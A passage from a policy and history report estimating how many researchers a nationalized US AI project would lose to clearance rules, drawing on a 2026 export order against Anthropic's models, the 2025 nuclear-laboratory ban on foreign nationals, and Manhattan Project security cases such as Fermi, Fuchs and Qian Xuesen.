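These rates probably understate how many would leave after a takeover, because they come from people who could keep doing their work. Anyone the government refused access would lose that reason to stay. Newer graduates also seem more willing to leave. According to The Economist, 12 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees were back in China in 2019, and 28 percent were in 2025. Part of the increase may be because China-based authors now publish much more at the conference. But a lab's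 non-citizens are disproportionately recent graduates, so the share who would leave is probably higher than the 13 percent of Sheehan and Zhuang's group who left.

The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. The number who would go after a takeover is a separate question from what they would take with them.

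### Staff outside the United States

The estimates so far cover only research staff in the United States. An American project that absorbed Google's AI work would also have to clear Google DeepMind's researchers in London or continue without them. According to DW, the government's order in the June 2026 dispute could have kept Anthropic's employees in Canada and the United Kingdom from using the company's own models, even though both countries are close US allies.

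Suppose that a third of a company's researchers work in London and that 40 percent of its staff in the United States are not citizens. The project would then lose or have to make special arrangements for 60 percent of the researchers: the third in London and two fifths of the remaining two thirds. With the low and high estimates of the noncitizen share, the total would be 47 or 71 percent. The one-third share is an illustration. The total includes Americans in London because even a citizen with a clearance needs an approved place to do classified work.

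Moving the London staff to California would not solve the problem, since they would arrive on visas and be as ineligible for a clearance as other non-citizens. An agreement between the American and British governments would be more promising. Britain could vet its own nationals at DeepMind, and the United States could accept the result and share specified parts of the project. In the negotiations, the British government might want a share in the results or a say in how the project uses them. The agreement would also do little for London researchers who are neither British nor American. If they made up most of the office, the project could still lose much of the staff it meant to keep.

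### Citizens who would refuse

Some researchers who could get a clearance would not want one. If the government bought a lab outright, the main reason would be pay. Federal salaries are capped far below what the labs pay, and LawAI warned that conflict-of-interest rules create steep barriers for people who hold stock options or other equity in AI companies. Officials might have to sell these holdings, and restrictions on their later work could last longer than a short period of service. LawAI was writing about experts borrowed by the government in a crisis, but permanent federal employees would have the same conflicts. A contract would avoid most of this, because staff would keep their private employer and usually their equity.

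Researchers at frontier labs already publish less than they once did, so a secret project's ban on publishing would change little for many of them. It would matter more to the 14 percent of CSET's leading researchers who held company and university posts at the same time, since a professor's reputation and students depend on open work. Some citizens would also rather decline a clearance than end foreign collaborations or explain them to an investigator. Of the 217 researchers, 82 had written at least one paper with colleagues in China.

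Vetting itself may deter Chinese Americans more than others. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The survey covered all fields and included non-citizens, so it does not measure how many Chinese American engineers at a lab would refuse vetting, but it suggests that some would hesitate to give investigators their bank records and a list of relatives abroad. The drug rules would deter other people, including some who would probably pass but don't want to describe past drug use on a federal form.

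Some employees would object to secret or military work on principle. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote in 2025 that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because he disagreed with Anthropic executives' statements about China, according to Metz and Tan. He could protest by moving to another American lab. If the government took over every frontier lab, researchers with similar objections could avoid working for it only by leaving frontier work or the country, and many might stay in their jobs.

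Protest letters are a weak guide to how many people would resign. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned, or roughly one signer in 330. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and this one asked Google to change course, which it did by letting the contract lapse. Most signers also did not work on Maven. In a takeover, every researcher would have to decide whether to seek a clearance, and those who refused might lose their jobs or be moved to unclassified work. The resignation rate among signers would therefore probably be much higher than in 2018. People who never signed a letter might also leave over pay or privacy.

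No study gives a rate of refusal for this situation. The estimate here is the number of non-citizens in a lab's American offices plus the number of citizens who refuse, assumed to be 5 percent of citizens in the low case and 20 percent in the high case.

| Per 1,000 researchers in the US | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens | 200 | 560 |
| Citizens | 800 | 440 |
| Citizens who refuse | 40 | 88 |
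| Total without a clearance | 240 | 648 |

The refusal rates are guesses, but the total depends much more on citizenship. In the low case, a quarter of all citizens would have to refuse for refusals to equal the number of non-citizens. In the high case, non-citizens would outnumber refusals even if every citizen refused. The total leaves out citizens whom adjudicators would turn down, and it counts as lost any non-citizen who might receive a Limited Access Authorization.

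## What happened when foreign staff were shut out in 2025 and 2026

By those estimates, a takeover would leave between a quarter and two thirds of a lab's US research staff without clearances. No frontier lab has had to work that way for long, but the federal government shut foreign researchers out of advanced technical work twice in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 a new law closed the nuclear weapons laboratories to citizens of four countries. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's two most advanced models.

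### A ban that officials considered and dropped

Officials had discussed barring foreign staff from frontier models across the industry before they did it at one company. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on models with advanced hacking abilities. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) described it as a voluntary framework, in which developers are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other partners. Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* cited a source who knew of the early discussions and said that someone had suggested banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but that the idea never made it into a draft. Just Security, relaying a report in The Information, added that industry pushback had kept it out. Neither account gives the proposed wording,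 so it is unclear whether the officials meant all non-citizens or only some nationalities.

In the same week, however, Trump signed a national security memorandum that directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by helping to vet staff. If the government is offering to vet a lab's foreign researchers, it presumably expects them to keep working there.

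### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The two are versions of the same model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public a few days earlier with safeguards against misuse, and had offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a limited group of organizations.

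The Commerce Department used export law to shut out foreign staff. According to Just Security, the letter required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model to any other country or releasing it to any foreign person, even one in the United States. This applied the deemed export rule to a whole model, and The National Law Review called it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

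Export law doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order should not have applied to Anthropic's green-card holders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that one of the company's best-known researchers was exempt for this reason. The distinction confused the press. Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* had listed the same man among those who might lose access. A clearance requirement would have excluded him and every other green-card holder, so a takeover would affect more of Anthropic's staff than the order did.

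In principle, Anthropic could have applied for licenses for its excluded employees, but this would not have kept them working when the order took effect the same evening. An ordinary deemed export application covers one person, so a company with many foreign employees would need many applications. Officials use the employee's resume to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide.

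The government seems to have been concerned about the model's safeguards rather than about staff. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the warning had come from Amazon. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, and it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the flaw was. Barring Anthropic's foreign engineers did nothing to repair the safeguards, and some of those engineers may have been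 the people best able to do it.

Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because it could not sort its users by nationality. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out. Many requests to a model come from other companies' software and can't be traced to a person, and The National Law Review warned that the controls could cover those requests too. Employees are much easier to sort, because employers in the United States have to check each new hire's right to work. The general shutdown therefore resulted from selling the models to the public, and a classified project with no public customers would not face the same problem.

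The order took effect within hours. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had set up a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and an error message a minute later, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. If the 90-minute deadline was real, Anthropic missed it, got an extension, or cut off other users first. In each case, foreign staff had no time to finish experiments or hand over their work.

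### Eighteen days of negotiation

The pressure to reverse the order came mainly from people who wanted to use the models. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026) reported that by Monday 15 June more than 50 cybersecurity leaders had signed a letter to the administration, arguing that the restrictions hampered efforts to stop digital attacks. Anthropic's staff were due to meet Commerce officials.

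The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reported on 16 June that the people most alarmed were foreign-born engineers at Anthropic's rivals and the executives who employed them. Albergotti thought that if the government applied the same rule to every lab, building frontier models would become unprofitable and possibly illegal, because so many of the people who work on them are foreign. The claim about illegality goes too far, since a lab could legally continue with citizens and green-card holders, though it would lose a large part of its staff.

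Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, reportedly took over the negotiations from Amodei. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted" American organizations. The press reports on this step are about customers and don't mention whether Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to the model.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that, according to his letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments concerned the nationality of its staff. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Just Security noted that the settlement covered only these two models, so the government could issue a similar order against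 another lab at any time.

### What the excluded employees did

There is no public account of how Anthropic's foreign staff spent those 18 days. Anthropic had not commented on their internal access when the Financial Express wrote about the order. According to a short item in the newsletter AInauten, *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them*, employees were reportedly unsettled and some saw the order as deliberate pressure on the company. The item is second-hand and does not mention what they were working on. There is also no public report of anyone resigning because of the order.

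Under the terms of the order, foreign staff could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, which stayed online. They could presumably also plan experiments, write code and work on projects that did not involve the two restricted models. They could not test Fable 5, study its failures or use it as a tool. Losing it as a tool would matter more each year as labs rely on their own models to write code. They still knew how the company had trained the models.

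The lack of reported resignations is weak evidence of what people would do in a takeover. Eighteen days is less time than most people need to find a new job. Researchers on temporary work visas have another reason to wait, because if they lose their job they usually have only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. News reports also said that Anthropic was negotiating, and the models came back before anybody had to choose between staying and leaving. If someone decided in June to look for work elsewhere and left in the fall, the departure would look like ordinary turnover.

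The order also caused much less lost work than a takeover would. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 researchers are not citizens, the central guess from the workforce estimates, and that all of them lost access. They would lose about 240 person-months of restricted work in 18 days and 4,800, or 20 times as much, in the first year of a takeover. The actual loss in June was below 240 person-months because green-card holders kept their access. Even citizens would lose more time in a takeover than foreign staff lost in June, because the average wait for a Top Secret clearance is more than 13 times as long as the order lasted.

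### The ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The Energy Department's exclusion lasted longer. Three of the department's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Starting on 15 April 2025, Section 3112 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the NNSA's laboratories unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. Foreign nationals could not hold clearances there anyway, so the ban mostly ended unclassified work and visits.

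The best public evidence on its effects comes from a hearing of the U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 20 February 2025, eight weeks before the deadline, published as *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). Geraldine Richmond, who had been the department's under secretary for science and innovation under President Biden, told the senators that the laboratories would have to dismiss "close to a thousand or something like that" and that rival countries could easily recruit these people. Her number was a rough recollection, and she said she lacked the depth of knowledge of the official who had overseen the weapons laboratories during her term.

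The laboratories didn't fight the ban. Richmond reported that five laboratory directors, three or four of them from NNSA laboratories, had appeared before a House committee the previous week, and that they had accepted the rule and were ready to apply it. This may mean that they thought they could manage without the affected staff, or only that directors of government laboratories rarely criticize a law in front of Congress.

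Neither the hearing nor the later letter from senators seeking a wider ban gives the number of waivers, actual dismissals or abandoned projects. Without the number of waivers, it is hard to know how far Richmond's figure of a thousand overstated the effect. A count of dismissals would understate the effect if people left before the deadline because they expected to lose their jobs. Paul Dabbar, who had run the department's science programs in Trump's first term, suggested at the hearing that the department keep a list of waivers so that the committee could check them.

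Senators in the same hearing disagreed about how many American staff the Energy Department had laid off just days earlier. Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, said 1,800. Mike Lee, the Republican chairman, said fewer than 700, with fewer than 50 at the NNSA. These layoffs were unrelated to nationality, but they raised the same security worry. Heinrich said that financial distress is probably the leading warning sign that someone could be recruited by a foreign power, and Richmond said she had recently been offered $40,000 for one hour's work in China. People who lose their jobs over citizenship would be under the same financial pressure and would have less reason to feel loyal.

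### The campaign for a full ban

The 2025 ban was narrower than some senators wanted. The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted 17 to 0 for a measure to close all the national laboratories to citizens of adversary countries, with waivers where the benefits outweighed the risks. Lee said the Energy Committee's previous chairman kept it out of the defense act. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, told the hearing that about 8,000 of the 40,000 foreign scientists who visited the laboratories in a year were Chinese or Russian, and that American scientists got no comparable access in return.

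On 13 January 2026, Cotton and ten other Republican senators wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, asking him to bar Chinese nationals from all national laboratory sites, information and technology. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, the administration's AI program at the department, which The Washington Times (2026) compared to the Manhattan Project. The senators wrote that the department had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in recent years, not counting permanent residents, who they thought might add hundreds or even thousands more. The 3,200 figure is hard to compare with Cotton's earlier one, which included Russians and may reflect a different way of counting visits. The newspaper reported no reply from Wright.

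The letter went further than Cotton had at the hearing, where he said he was not talking about naturalized citizens or even legal permanent residents. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues presented permanent residents as part of the problem, and the ban they proposed on all Chinese nationals would cover green card holders. A Chinese researcher with a green card could have kept working on Anthropic's models in June 2026, but not on the Genesis Mission under the senators' proposal. Rules of this kind can become stricter quickly, and a researcher deciding whether to stay in the country would probably take that into account.

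The senators argued that vetting cannot solve the problem because the number of applicants can overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff, who can't reliably identify members of the Chinese Communist Party anyway. They added that Beijing can force even a researcher with no ties to the government to hand over what he has learned. This last argument is the strongest, because it applies to people who pass every check. But not everyone who accepts it wants a ban. *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, given earlier to the Energy Committee, cited China's 2017 intelligence law and warned that even well-meaning Chinese researchers may have to share information. Kaushik still wanted the laboratories to keep recruiting from abroad while tightening security.

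If legal compulsion is the decisive risk, then citizenship matters more than anything an investigator could learn about a particular person. But the Chinese government can also compel a scientist to reveal what she learned before the ban, and more easily if she goes home. A ban therefore protects future results much better than past ones, which makes it more valuable in a fast-moving field like AI.

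The witnesses at the 2025 hearing disagreed about what the default should be. Dabbar wanted to refuse all nationals of adversary countries unless a senior official granted a waiver. He said such approvals came up to his level when he was at the department, and he believed it had since passed many of them down to the laboratories. Anna Puglisi, formerly the government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, favored clear rules that would let researchers who accept them collaborate quickly. She warned that shutting out foreign researchers would help China as much as ignoring the problem. She also said that what is stolen is often know-how, including knowledge of what does not work.

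Richmond defended collaboration on research that scientists intend to publish anyway, and cited figures showing that 81 percent of Chinese graduates were still in the United States after ten years. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, asked Dabbar whether a total ban would make the country lose out on scientific breakthroughs. Dabbar pointed to China's record of theft and the flexibility of waivers. No one at the hearing estimated the scientific loss.

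### How far the two cases carry over to a takeover

The weapons laboratories lost a much smaller share of their people than a frontier lab would. Lee said the NNSA had more than 70,000 employees and contractors. A thousand dismissals would be about 1.4 percent of them, or about 3 percent if only half worked at the laboratories. At a frontier lab, non-citizens alone would make up 20 percent of the research staff even on the low estimate. Ordinary turnover can take 3 percent of an institution's people in a year without changing how it works, so the laboratories' readiness to comply is poor evidence that a frontier lab could cope with losing its foreign staff.

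The laboratories also had about four months' notice, compared with one evening for Anthropic. They already separated classified from open work, and their on-site counterintelligence officers already screened staff, travel and foreign contacts. A planned takeover would probably fall between the two cases, since the government would have time to prepare but the lab would not have long experience of dividing its research by secrecy level. The June order shows that officials can impose a nationality rule on a lab before anyone has worked out who will do the excluded people's jobs.

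The June order is a less useful guide to how long such a rule would last. It immediately hurt Anthropic and its customers, including American security teams that wanted the models back. If the government classified a lab's research, the lab would have fewer outside customers to complain, and the excluded researchers could not publicly describe what the project was losing. An unworkable rule could therefore last longer in a nationalized project than it did at Anthropic.

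In both cases, the people shut out could also look for work elsewhere in the United States. A chemist barred from Los Alamos could apply to a university or one of the 14 other national laboratories, and a researcher locked out of Mythos 5 could apply to OpenAI or Google. If the government took over every frontier lab, the second researcher would not have that choice.

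## Foreign scientists in wartime and early Cold War secret projects

The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946, relied heavily on foreign scientists. Refugees from Germany, Italy and Hungary were among its leading physicists, and many people started work before their background checks were finished. At least one of the refugees was a Soviet spy. In 1950, months after that spy's arrest, officials excluded Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, from secret work, and he later led China's missile program. Opponents of excluding foreign researchers often cite both episodes, but the evidence is more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

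### Italian citizens on the bomb project

Enrico Fermi, whose experiments led to the discovery of nuclear fission, fled Mussolini's Italy in 1938 and was still an Italian citizen when American atomic research began. *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces how officials handled him. In September 1940 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, withheld information from Fermi while waiting for the Army's opinion. After "a good deal of protest" the Army cleared Fermi for a small part of the work at Columbia University, in a subordinate role. In the summer of 1941 he needed a 90-day permit to travel and could visit only five named places.

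Bush obtained full clearance for Fermi in late 1942, at about the time the government stopped treating Italian citizens as enemy aliens. The Army and Navy were still reluctant to clear such people, and Bush used this to argue that the atomic project needed its own security system. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, 19 months before he became an American citizen.

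General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, kept Fermi under close watch. Fermi was not allowed to fly, or to walk alone in the evening, and a bodyguard drove him everywhere. Groves's biographer Robert Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, added that the guard had orders to listen to Fermi's conversations and hide that he understood Italian. In 1944 officials still worried that Fermi would take the project's secrets back to Italy after the war.

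Emilio Segrè, a former student of Fermi's, was also an Italian citizen when he joined Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, in 1943. The next year his group found that plutonium from reactors split spontaneously too often to work in the simplest bomb design, and the laboratory had to reorganize around a harder one. If officials had admitted only American citizens, someone else would have had to discover the problem in time.

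The two men had arrived in 1938 and early 1939, and both became citizens in 1944, after the usual five years of residence. Britain moved much faster in 1943, when it made the Austrian physicist Otto Frisch a British subject within about a week so that he could join its team at Los Alamos. Groves waived the citizenship requirement for another member of the team, Joseph Rotblat, who remained a Polish citizen.

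Wellerstein doubted that the Manhattan Project would have succeeded without its scientists of German, Hungarian and Italian descent, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner. A rule requiring U.S. citizenship would still have allowed Wigner, who became a citizen in 1937, and Bethe and Teller, who became citizens in 1941, before the Army took over the project. It would have excluded Enrico Fermi, Emilio Segrè and the British team. Most of the refugees had arrived early enough to qualify for citizenship before or during the war, whereas a Chinese graduate student who joins a frontier lab today typically needs about 15 years to become a citizen.

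### Working first, checking later

The Manhattan Project's leaders weighed the risk each scientist posed against what he could contribute, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Groves recalled that finishing the bomb quickly was the top priority, even in clearance decisions. Scientists who had recently come from abroad often got a more thorough investigation after a routine first check.

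Even citizens started work before their background checks were complete. While recruiting staff for Los Alamos, director J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote that three of his early recruits were citizens with at least a "two-bit" clearance, apparently a quick preliminary one, and that he was sure an investigation would find them satisfactory. The Military Policy Committee (MPC), which oversaw the project, was told in August 1943 that Los Alamos had set up a "system of vouching" because many essential people could not be properly cleared. Presumably a trusted colleague vouched for each of them.

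The Army handled the Manhattan Project's security, and the FBI did not take over investigations of atomic staff until 1947. Modern comparisons sometimes describe a much stricter system. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, for example, incorrectly claimed that the FBI rigorously checked all of the project's nearly 129,000 workers.

Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance when Groves put him in charge of Los Alamos in February 1943. His wife, brother and sister-in-law had been Communists, and he had donated to party-supported causes until the spring of 1942. On 29 June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested replacing him or training a possible successor, but preferred to warn Oppenheimer that the government knew about his ties and to assign him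 bodyguards who would also watch him.

Groves visited Los Alamos and orally ordered Oppenheimer's clearance on 15 July. Five days later he told his staff in writing to clear Oppenheimer without delay, whatever information they had about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later recalled in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that his security officers "could not and would not clear him". In a passage of his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, he explained that he had read the original evidence himself and decided that Oppenheimer's value outweighed the risk. On 29 July, in *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, Groves (1943) asked Oppenheimer to stop flying and to use a guard when driving about town, especially after dark.

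Historians have found no convincing evidence that Oppenheimer passed on secrets, so Groves's decision to clear him seems to have been right. But it depended on one general's willingness to take the blame. In 1954 Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law then in force, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project, withdrew the clearance that year.

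Less important scientists did not get the same treatment. According to the Nuclear Museum, an online history of the project, officials refused clearance to several of Oppenheimer's circle at Berkeley because of their Communist ties. They included Joseph Weinberg, whom Oppenheimer had insisted on hiring, and David Bohm, whose doctoral research was useful enough for the project to classify. Without a clearance, Bohm could not see his own results, and Oppenheimer had to assure the university that they deserved a degree. A nationalized AI project would also cut some researchers off from their own results.

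After counterintelligence agents identified Berkeley employees who were passing information to the Soviet consulate, the laboratory dismissed them. When it could, the Army then drafted them into harmless posts where officers could watch them.

### Compartments and their cost

Groves compartmentalized information so that each person learned only what the job required. In June 1943 he agreed with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, on what their two sites could share and which scientists could share it. The project also divided up plant blueprints and split its orders among suppliers so that few people could see the whole project.

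Many scientists thought compartmentalization wasted time. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, told Congress after the war that compartments had kept researchers from realizing they could produce enough uranium for a bomb, and that the project could have had it 18 months earlier. Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos after about a month, partly over the secrecy. James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded that the Army had probably been right to insist on it, but thought it had wasted talent and time.

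Los Alamos was a partial exception. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* explains that the government built the laboratory on an isolated site because officials thought universities were too porous. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let cleared scientists there discuss one another's problems. In return, information could reach Los Alamos from the other sites but generally could not leave it. A spy at Los Alamos could therefore see much more of the project than a spy at another site.

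### Klaus Fuchs

The spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933. British officials had several chances to learn about his politics. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional staff study, the British government knew by 1941 that Gestapo reports described him as a Communist. Officials could not verify the claim and had reason to distrust it because it came from the Nazi secret police. The study also quotes the writer Rebecca West, who said that a British tribunal had accepted his party membership as proof that he opposed the Nazis.

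In 1940 Britain interned Fuchs as an enemy alien and sent him to Canada. He was back in Scotland by January 1941, and a few months later the physicist Rudolf Peierls invited him to join secret atomic work in Birmingham. Peierls recalled that officials at first told him to tell Fuchs "as little as possible", according to *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on the research blog Coldspur, which draws on British security files. MI5, the domestic security service, asked the Birmingham police about Fuchs, and they had nothing against him. Peierls had also vouched for him. Fuchs became a British citizen in August 1942, and by then he was passing atomic secrets to Soviet intelligence or about to start.

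When Fuchs came to New York with a British team in December 1943, the British government assured the Manhattan Project in writing that he was trustworthy. The Americans accepted this "without further inquiry", in the Joint Committee's words, because Britain was a sovereign ally. They did not ask what evidence supported the assurance or request an FBI check. The FBI could have found at least one lead in the United States, since Fuchs had a sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose husband had been a Communist Party member. In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, where the British team had access to all information and reports.

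The committee blamed this mainly on the pressures of war and a three-nation partnership, and added that the Army had been looking for German, Italian and Japanese agents while the Soviet Union was an ally. Even more time might not have been enough to vet Fuchs, because he had grown up in Germany, where nobody could interview his old acquaintances during the war.

The later record gives little reason to think a proper investigation would have caught Fuchs. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for a visit to Washington about two weeks after the British requested it, again without asking the FBI to investigate. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the security service reviewed his record after he joined Harwell, Britain's atomic research center, including the prewar allegations, and found nothing incriminating. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by deciphering Soviet messages.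 Colleagues had thought him unusually careful about security, and the Joint Committee noted that he avoided talking about politics.

Fuchs's case also shows that compartments can do little against someone who understands the whole subject. Karl Cohen, who led the theoretical group at Columbia's uranium laboratory, wrote to the committee that a few facts about the uranium enrichment plant largely determined the rest, so Fuchs could have worked out the American program "from only scattered pieces of information". Cohen also believed that Fuchs could have sent Moscow a good outline before he reached New York, because British physicists weren't divided into compartments as the Americans were. Barring him from American sites would have limited the damage but not prevented all of it.

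The committee estimated that four betrayers, including Fuchs, had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought that Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviets about a year. Neither estimate drew on Soviet records, and Szilard's claim that secrecy had cost the Americans 18 months was equally hard to test. Fuchs had also contributed to the American bomb, and Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, called him one of the most valuable men in the division.

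### The American-born spies

Three of the four people the committee listed were Europeans. Allan Nunn May was British by birth, and Bruno Pontecorvo was an Italian who later became a British citizen. Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but nobody had proved that he spied before then. The fourth was David Greenglass, an American machinist in the Army who had joined the Young Communist League at 16. At Los Alamos he made molds for the explosive lenses that compressed the bomb's plutonium core, and he gave a Soviet courier sketches of them.

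Greenglass learned far more than his duties required, but he did not understand all of it. When a Soviet official asked for a formula describing the lenses, he could not supply it. The courier later offered to visit Greenglass again, but the courier's Soviet superior decided the trip was not worth making. A thief with Greenglass's training could do much more harm at an AI lab, because copying a file of model weights does not require understanding the model.

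Theodore Hall, who was missing from the committee's list, understood much more. A New Yorker with a Harvard physics degree, he arrived at Los Alamos at 18. While on leave in New York in the fall of 1944, he contacted Soviet intelligence, and he passed on information about the plutonium bomb. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The codebreakers who exposed Fuchs also identified Hall, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. He did not confess, and prosecutors could not use the decoded messages without revealing that the code was broken, so he was never charged. The public learned of his role only in the 1990s.

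Besides Hall, researchers after 2000 identified two more American-born Soviet spies, George Koval and Oscar Seborer. These cases bring the total to four Americans and two Britons who definitely spied, whereas the list of 1951 had suggested that foreigners were the main danger. A rule admitting only US citizens would have kept out Fuchs, the most damaging of the spies, but it would also have kept out Fermi and Segrè while admitting Hall and Greenglass. During the war, officials did not know how badly they had been deceived. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's internal history claimed in 1944 that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information.

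### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, whose name Americans then spelled Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States from China in 1935 to study aeronautics. He took his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped start its rocket research, which became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the war the U.S. government let him do classified research while he was still a Chinese citizen. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American mission and questioned captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. By 1949 he was running a jet propulsion center at Caltech and had applied for American citizenship.

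In June 1950, four months after Fuchs's arrest, the Army withdrew Qian's clearance. The FBI believed that he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, and the evidence was thin. Some of his friends had been Communists, and investigators had a document that they thought listed him under another name. Much of his field was classified, so he lost most of his reason to stay and told Caltech that he would go back to China.

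Officials now distrusted Qian with new secrets but could not erase the ones he already knew, a problem that a nationalized AI project would also face. Dan Kimball, the Navy's under secretary, reportedly said he would rather shoot Qian than let him leave. Customs officers seized about 1,800 pounds of his papers, and supposed code books among them turned out to be tables of logarithms. The immigration service detained him for about two weeks. It then ruled that he should be deported as a former Communist, but other officials would not let him leave the country. For five years he lived near Los Angeles, could not leave the county without permission, and reported regularly to the immigration service. During that time he wrote a textbook on control engineering.

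The Eisenhower administration let Qian leave the United States in 1955, during talks in Geneva at which China released captured American airmen. He sailed in September. Early the next year he proposed a missile and aviation program to the Chinese leadership, and in October 1956 he became the first head of the institute that built China's missiles. He taught basic rocketry to its young staff, most of whom had never seen a missile. China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

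Historians, including Qian's biographer Iris Chang, usually credit him more as an organizer and adviser than as the designer of particular weapons. In the popular account, American suspicion gave China its missiles, and Kimball later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. China's first missile was a copy of the Soviet R-2, which descended from the German V-2. Moscow supplied sample missiles, drawings and engineers until it withdrew its experts in 1960. Qian had not worked on classified American projects since 1950, before the United States began its main effort to build intercontinental missiles.

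China also had other people who could have led the work. Ren Xinmin, Tu Shou'e, Liang Shoupan and Huang Weilu, four engineers whom the Chinese space program honors as its elders, had studied in the United States or Britain and returned voluntarily by 1949. Other scientists, several of them also trained abroad, led the work on the atomic bomb that China tested in 1964. With Soviet help and engineers like these, China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian, though perhaps a few years later and with less support from its leaders.

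It is also uncertain whether he would have stayed in California if the Army had left him alone. His application for citizenship suggests that he meant to, but according to official Chinese accounts he always planned to return. The evidence best supports the conclusion that, by excluding him, the United States lost an outstanding engineer and gave China a capable leader for a program it would have started anyway. The five-year delay made his American knowledge less current but did not reduce his ability to teach, recruit and plan.

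### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

A modern project would find its best foreign scientists as hard to replace as the Manhattan Project did, and it would probably face the same pressure to let people start work before their checks were complete. The comparison is weaker for other staff. The Joint Committee estimated that about 200,000 people worked on the wartime atomic projects, of whom only a few hundred knew enough to reveal much of importance. A frontier lab has no comparable construction and plant workforce, so a much larger share of its staff would know something worth stealing.

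The war also made it easier to trust refugees. Fermi and Bethe had fled governments that the United States was fighting and had strong reasons to want them beaten. But hating one enemy did not guarantee loyalty to the United States. Fuchs had also fled Nazi Germany, and he passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Most Chinese researchers at American labs today came to study or work rather than to escape, and many have parents in China whom the authorities could pressure.

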